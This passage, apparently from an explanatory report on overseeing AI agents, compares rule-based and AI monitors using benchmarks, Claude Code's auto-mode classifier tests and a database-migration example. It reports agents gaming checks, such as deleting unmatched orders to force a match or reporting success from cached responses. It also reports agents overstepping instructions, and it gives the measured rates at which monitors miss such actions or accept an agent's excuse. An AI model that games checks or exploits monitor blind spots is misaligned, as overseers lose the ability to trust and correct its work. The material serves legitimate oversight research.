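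Many violations go undetected because nobody wrote a rule against them. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken SOPBench's procedures, and ContrAgent caught 75% of them. Giving it perfect information about the most important predicate raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers attribute the violations it missed to gaps in the contracts. SOPBench's tasks have explicit procedures, so the gaps would probably be larger for a plan that an agent had just written.

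A monitor also examines only the path that an agent takes. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes an email system in which a developer forgets to connect the step that drafts ordinary replies to the step that sends them. A monitor can't find the mistake until an email arrives that needs an ordinary reply. Their program finds it beforehand by checking the whole workflow, but this works only if developers have laid out the workflow as a graph. The database plan could have a similar gap if it gave no way to return to the old server, and the engineer might discover this only when the comparison failed at half past five.

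### Choosing the rules

Someone who doesn't know what a plan's steps are for will have trouble writing good rules about them. In the failing disk example, the agent puts a checked copy of the data on a spare machine, then asks to wipe the old server before returning it to the rental company. The copy rule allows this, but the deletion rule forbids it. An engineer who knows that step 7 protects the data can drop the deletion rule, or have the monitor ask for approval instead of blocking the wipe. Without knowing that purpose, an engineer who reads "seven days" in the plan has no basis for choosing between the rules.

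The switch rule also depends on knowing how long a condition has to last. A match is useful only while the data stays the same, so every new write should cancel it:

G (write → ((¬switch U match) ∨ G ¬switch))

An engineer wouldn't think to add this without knowing why the shop stays closed after the comparison. Kernels are the conditions that must hold at each point for the rest of the plan to work. They provide a first list of things to monitor, but someone still has to know the preconditions that go into them.

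Language models can lose the purpose of a guideline when they turn it into a rule. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to turn safety guidelines into AgentSpec rules. One vague guideline said not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, and o1's rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Other rules were too narrow, protecting the sensitive files named in the examples but not similar ones. A similar error occurred in VIGIL with a policy that restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The model that translated the policy dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

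Newer models can do this translation well when the policy is clear. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Agent-C performed exactly as well as handwritten ones. But the model worked from a detailed retail policy, and people who understood the business had already decided what needed protecting.

For routine work, which is much of what companies do, this knowledge arguably has to exist only once. An expert can write the rules for moving databases, and every engineer in the company can then use them without knowing the reasons. ContrAgent's contracts are reusable in this way, even with different models. The argument is weaker when a plan has unusual steps or an alarm goes off, because the engineer on duty then has to decide whether to override the rule. With the disk failing, an engineer who knew the deletion rule but not the reason for it might keep the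 block in place until the disk died.

### Where monitors decide the matter

Monitors can be useful without understanding anything, because they are fast enough for a company to check every action of every agent, which no team of engineers could do. ContrAgent's checks typically took between 0.1 and 0.6 milliseconds per call in tests with live or recorded agents, and AgentSpec's took a few milliseconds. VIGIL needed about a quarter of a second for its checks, plus four seconds for a language model to translate the policy.

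The checks also give the same verdict every time they run on the same trace, so an engineer who writes a new rule after an accident can run it on last year's logs and see how often it would have fired. And a monitor keeps applying its rules however many requests it handles, whereas people start approving them automatically after seeing many.

Specific rules also raise far fewer false alarms than a check for any departure from the plan's wording. In an earlier example, that kind of check raised 405 alarms in 1,000 runs, and nine were real. On recorded SOPBench runs, ContrAgent caught about 75% of the violations and wrongly flagged less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models tested. At those rates, the overseer would get at most about 17 alarms from the same 1,000 runs, seven or eight of them real. This estimate is optimistic because the benchmark's violations break written procedures,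 while a run that defeats a plan's purpose may not break any rule.

The monitor's advantages are decisive when the engineer can state a condition exactly, a program can check it without relying on the agent, and the dangerous action has to pass through the monitor. An attempt to delete the old server at three in the morning on the second day meets all three requirements. The engineer may be asleep, however well they understand step 7, and nobody can undo the deletion later. Blocking the deletion by mistake would usually cost only another day's rent.

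Step 5 only partly meets the requirements. A program can compare every record faster and more reliably than a person, so the engineer should automate the comparison. But someone still has to decide what counts as a match and when new data cancels a match.

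## Can an AI monitor hold the purpose for the overseer?

A second language model could make some judgments that a rule can't. The engineer would give this AI monitor the request, the plan and the agent's trajectory, and ask it to flag any action that doesn't serve the plan's purpose. Nobody would have to define in advance what counts as copying the data. The monitor can read that every record must reach the new server in the intent statement, see that the agent loaded a backup made at ten o'clock, and work out that two and a half hours of orders are missing.

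How well an AI monitor catches departures from a plan's purpose depends a lot on what the engineer asks it to check. Task Shield, a defense against hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal. If a web page tells the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, that call plainly fails the check. The check works less well against shortcuts. Loading the backup helps fill the new server, and deleting 312 unmatched orders helps get a match, so a monitor could reasonably pass both. It would be better to check whether an action leaves every later step with what it needs, but then the monitor has to know the plan's causal links or work them out.

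### Checking actions against the request

Programmers already rely on such a monitor, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes tool outputs, because hostile text usually arrives through them. Including both the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.

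During the database move, this classifier could see the intent statement the engineer had typed and the command that loads the backup, but not the agent's explanation of step 7 or the fact that the newest order on the new server is from 9:58.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another test, which used clearly dangerous commands planted in coding sessions. An outside test, summarized in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, put permitted targets next to forbidden ones.

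| Test | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Planted dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Ambiguous permissions | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

Some misses in the last test occurred because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without the classifier's review. The classifier still missed 70% of the forbidden actions of the kind it does review.

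Anthropic examined the misses among the 52 real actions and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Rewording the classifier's instructions didn't solve this without unacceptable drawbacks.

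A false alarm rate of 0.4% is low, but it applies to each action. If the errors were independent, a run of 200 actions would have about a 55% chance of the monitor wrongly blocking at least one action. That is tolerable here because the agent usually tries another way.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

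The testers had less to lose than an engineer with a real database, and the company was testing its own product. But real users seem to behave similarly, since they approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, however, which suggests they think harder about a plan than about a command that follows many others.

### Finding the decisions a user would question

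It is harder to notice that a comparison program treats blank fields as matches than to see that wiping a server is dangerous. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which measures how well models find these less obvious decisions. It has three tests of 100 software examples each.

SpecGAP tests whether a monitor can notice requirements missing from a task description. The researchers deleted four or five rules from each description and left the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to find behavior in the code that the description no longer mentions and write a question about it for the user. For example, a deleted rule might say how to score unanswered questions, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

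SilentSwap covers changed behavior. The description stays complete, but five small changes to the code contradict it. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might accept similar ones. The software's existing tests still pass with all five changes in place. For each change, a separate hidden test passes on the original code and fails on the altered version, which proves that the behavior changed.

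FeedbackTrace uses recorded sessions in which a real user objected to something the agent had done. The researchers cut off each session just before the objection and asked the monitor to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation. In one example, an agent's cleanup risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

The main SpecGAP score, semantic F1, rewards a monitor for finding the missing rules and penalizes it for wrong findings. If w is the total credit for matches (1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial one), n is the number of findings and m is the number of missing rules, it simplifies to:

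F1 = 2w / (n + m)

A monitor that reports eight findings and fully identifies three of five missing rules scores 6/13, or about 0.46. Each test has three metrics, all running from 0 to 1. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among eight models:

| Test and metric | What it measures | Ordinary records | Records organized as a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: semantic F1 | Finding the missing rules without wrong findings | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
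| SpecGAP: question quality | Whether the question would settle the matter, for rules it found | 0.31 to 0.93 | 0.55 to 0.96 |
| SpecGAP: localization F1 | Pointing to the right code without wrong locations | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| SilentSwap: localization score | Overlap between the lines it named and the lines that changed | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| SilentSwap: localization correctness | 1 for locating all five changes, 0.5 for three or four | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.61 |
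| SilentSwap: change correctness | 1 for explaining all five changes, 0.5 for four | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: verification point alignment | 1 for naming the right decision, its effect and the choice the user faces, 0.5 for part of this | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: evidence support | 1 for evidence that fully and directly proves the point, 0.5 for weaker support | 0.35 to 0.59 | 0.37 to 0.60 |
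| FeedbackTrace: evidence hit rate | Share of sessions in which it cited at least one right piece of evidence | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 usually ranked near the top, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually at the bottom. Models did best at writing a useful question once they had found a missing rule.

In the last column, an ordinary program first groups related evidence into behaviors. In a session record, a behavior combines the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's report. The program then groups behaviors by function or task and links related groups, for example when one function calls another. For code, the monitor receives the parts that match the task description and their immediate neighbors. For a session, it receives the whole history, sorted by task.

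The graph helped most with locating evidence. For example, GLM-5.3's localization score on SilentSwap rose from 0.56 to 0.71, while its score for naming the right decision on FeedbackTrace rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Two AI judges graded six of the nine metrics, and they agreed on whether the graph had helped in 40 of 48 comparisons.

### Alarms and silence

In the main SilentSwap and FeedbackTrace tests, the monitors knew there was something to find. Sun and colleagues therefore also gave three models a mixture of examples, half of which contained nothing worth raising. With the graph, the models flagged these shares of the examples that did and didn't deserve it:

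| | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% and 22% | 86% and 58% | 94% and 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% and 20% | 88% and 22% | 58% and 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% and 16% | 76% and 12% | 54% and 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything on FeedbackTrace, so its 94% is less impressive than it looks. GLM-5.3 was far more selective, but suppose it had the same error rates on 1,000 database moves as on FeedbackTrace, and 1% of the moves defeated their purpose. It would raise about 164 alarms, five of them correct, and miss four or five of the ten bad moves. When it raised no alarm, the chance that a move was bad would fall only from 1% to about 0.55%, which should give the engineer little reassurance.

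Sun and colleagues also checked whether the monitors had missed decisions because they lacked the evidence. The model had the relevant events in every FeedbackTrace failure they examined, and in roughly 70 to 80% of the failures on the other two tests. Unlike a busy engineer, these monitors had no other work to do, but they still often failed to recognize which decision mattered.

The models ran with their reasoning turned off or set low, so they can probably do better. But users can't object to what they never notice, so FeedbackTrace probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

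The researchers also connected the graph to Codex as a review system and ran five research tasks with and without it. In one, a program had to check its connection to an outside service. All four checks passed because the program had reused a saved response, and without the review system Codex reported success. With the review system, Codex discovered that it had made no live request and said the connection remained unverified. One run per setting can't show how often this would happen, but the mistake is the kind an agent makes when it compares two lists of tables and logs a match.

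### Intervening before an irreversible action

A monitor that only writes reports can't stop an agent from deleting an order. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a supervising model can step in at the right time. Small models worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds, handling product recalls and correcting stock levels. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the task, the run so far and the pending action. It could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run.

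After an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before the pending action, made the replacement and let the original worker continue on its own. They did this five times, then did the same with the worker's original action, because a worker sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. They call the difference causal repair:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

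The supervisors watched 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded, without knowing which were which:

| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Average effect | Interventions in succeeding runs | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0 points |
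| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0 points |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but they often chose an action that didn't rescue it. Unnecessary interventions did no harm on average, though a few could still have been harmful. When models instead diagnosed failed runs afterward, one of Gemini 3.8 Flash's corrections raised a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The worker failed all five times with that correction, but had succeeded three times out of five with the original refund.

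These supervisors separated good runs from bad much better than the monitors in AgentMonBench did. They reasoned more before answering, which helps some models. In the diagnosis test, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points when it could reason for longer, although GPT-6.1 Sol gained little. The shop's policies were also written down, and each task had an exact right answer, while users of coding agents often don't state what they want. The simulation may therefore overstate how well the same models would supervise ordinary work.

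A model that could explain a failure couldn't always prevent it. On the same 62 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed a run afterward and 30.6 when it supervised live. It tended to step in early and make the worker read a document, but the worker could still repeat its mistake afterward. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks. For an engineer choosing a monitor, tests on live runs are therefore better evidence than diagnoses of past failures.

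### Training a monitor to steer

A supervisor could also learn from the results of its own interventions. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a steering agent to correct drift in agents that search for answers to questions. They define drift as a temporary subgoal crowding out the overall goal. In their example, an agent looking for an actress finds her in its first search, then runs three more searches on the same film.

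The steering agent first makes a quick estimate of how much an intervention would matter. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons about what to do and gives the searching agent some guidance. During training, the researchers paused searches partway through, tried several interventions and compared the results with searches that had continued undisturbed. The quick estimate learned to rank moments by:

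priority = average of |result with an intervention − result without one|

They compared steering with having the same model write a plan beforehand or check the answer at the end. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the agent's score out of 100 changed as follows:

| Supervision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planning beforehand | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| Checking at the end | −1.1 | +2.2 |
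| Steering during the search | +1.8 | +6.7 |

The trained steering agent intervened about once per question. When it intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.1 points, though some of that may have come from a stronger model helping a weaker one with the answers.

In one team of five agents, an untrained supervisor intervened whenever one agent passed work to another. This lowered the score by 7.1 points and raised the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the same arrangement gained 5.3 points.

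The method worked because the researchers knew the right answer to every training question. An engineer who trained a steering agent on database moves would need an equally reliable measure of success. If a run counted as successful whenever the two databases matched, the steering agent might learn to suggest deleting the unmatched orders.

### Would the monitor make the same mistake?

The case for AI monitors rests largely on how much they can read. The sessions in FeedbackTrace averaged about 54,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the longest had more than 300,000. No engineer could read every such record closely, but a model can read them all while the work is still going on. Models also do worse on longer sessions, however. For three models reading ordinary records, the average evidence hit rate fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. The graph raised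 the rate for the longest third to 0.53.

Critics worry that the monitor will misread the purpose in the same way as the executor. Suppose that a monitor which understands the plan misses a fraction m of bad runs, and that it shares the executor's misreading in a fraction s of them. If it misses all the runs where it shares the misreading, the total it misses is:

s + (1 − s)m

With m at 20%, a monitor that never shares the executor's misreading misses 20% of bad runs, while one that shares it half the time misses 60%. Nobody has measured s, the rate at which monitors share the misreading, well. The earlier case in which Claude Opus 4 accepted Claude Opus 4.1's excuse about preserving compatibility suggests that it isn't zero. Hiding the executor's explanations from the monitor, as Anthropic does, should reduce it. Using a model from another company may also help, but two unrelated models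 can still read "compare the two databases" in the same careless way.

Adding monitors also has limits. In Canale and Soulis' diagnosis test, there were 5 failures out of 62 that none of the 13 models could repair. Some of those may have needed more than one correction, so the result doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot.

The engineer can do more about s by giving the monitor the agent's seven steps along with a statement of intent written independently of the agent, so that the monitor can check the work against that statement.

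### Dividing the work

Current guidance on AI agents increasingly combines people with AI-assisted oversight. People decide at a few chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, while AI systems watch the rest of the work and bring uncertain cases to them. An agent that proves reliable can then earn more freedom. The evidence from Claude Code supports this division, since people examined plans but approved commands almost automatically. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the database move, the work might divide like this:

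| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| State the purpose and what matters most | The engineer |
| List what the plan leaves open | The AI monitor, with the engineer answering its questions |
| Read every action and result | The AI monitor |
| Count orders and block forbidden deletions | A rule-based monitor |
| Decide whether to switch traffic | The engineer, with the order counts on the screen |
| Decide what to do about an alarm | The engineer |

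The last task is easier if the alarm is well written. Sun and colleagues used three sentences for their reference answers, giving the agent's decision, its effect, and what the user should confirm. On the night the orders disappeared, a monitor could have written:

> The agent loaded the ten o'clock backup onto the new server, so the new server is missing every order placed between ten and half past midnight. The engineer should confirm whether to copy the data again from the old server.

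Even an engineer who had never thought about step 4 could act on this message, so for that one mistake the engineer could rely on the monitor to keep track of the purpose. A false alarm is harder to handle. If the monitor objected when the agent copied the data off the failing server and shut the server down, the engineer would have to know what step 7 protects to see that the shutdown was harmless.

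A company can find out in advance how often its monitor would make that mistake by giving it the same kind of prediction probes that the engineer gets. A model can answer hundreds of them in an afternoon, so its score would be much more precise than a person's score on ten. But someone who understands the plan still has to write the answer key.
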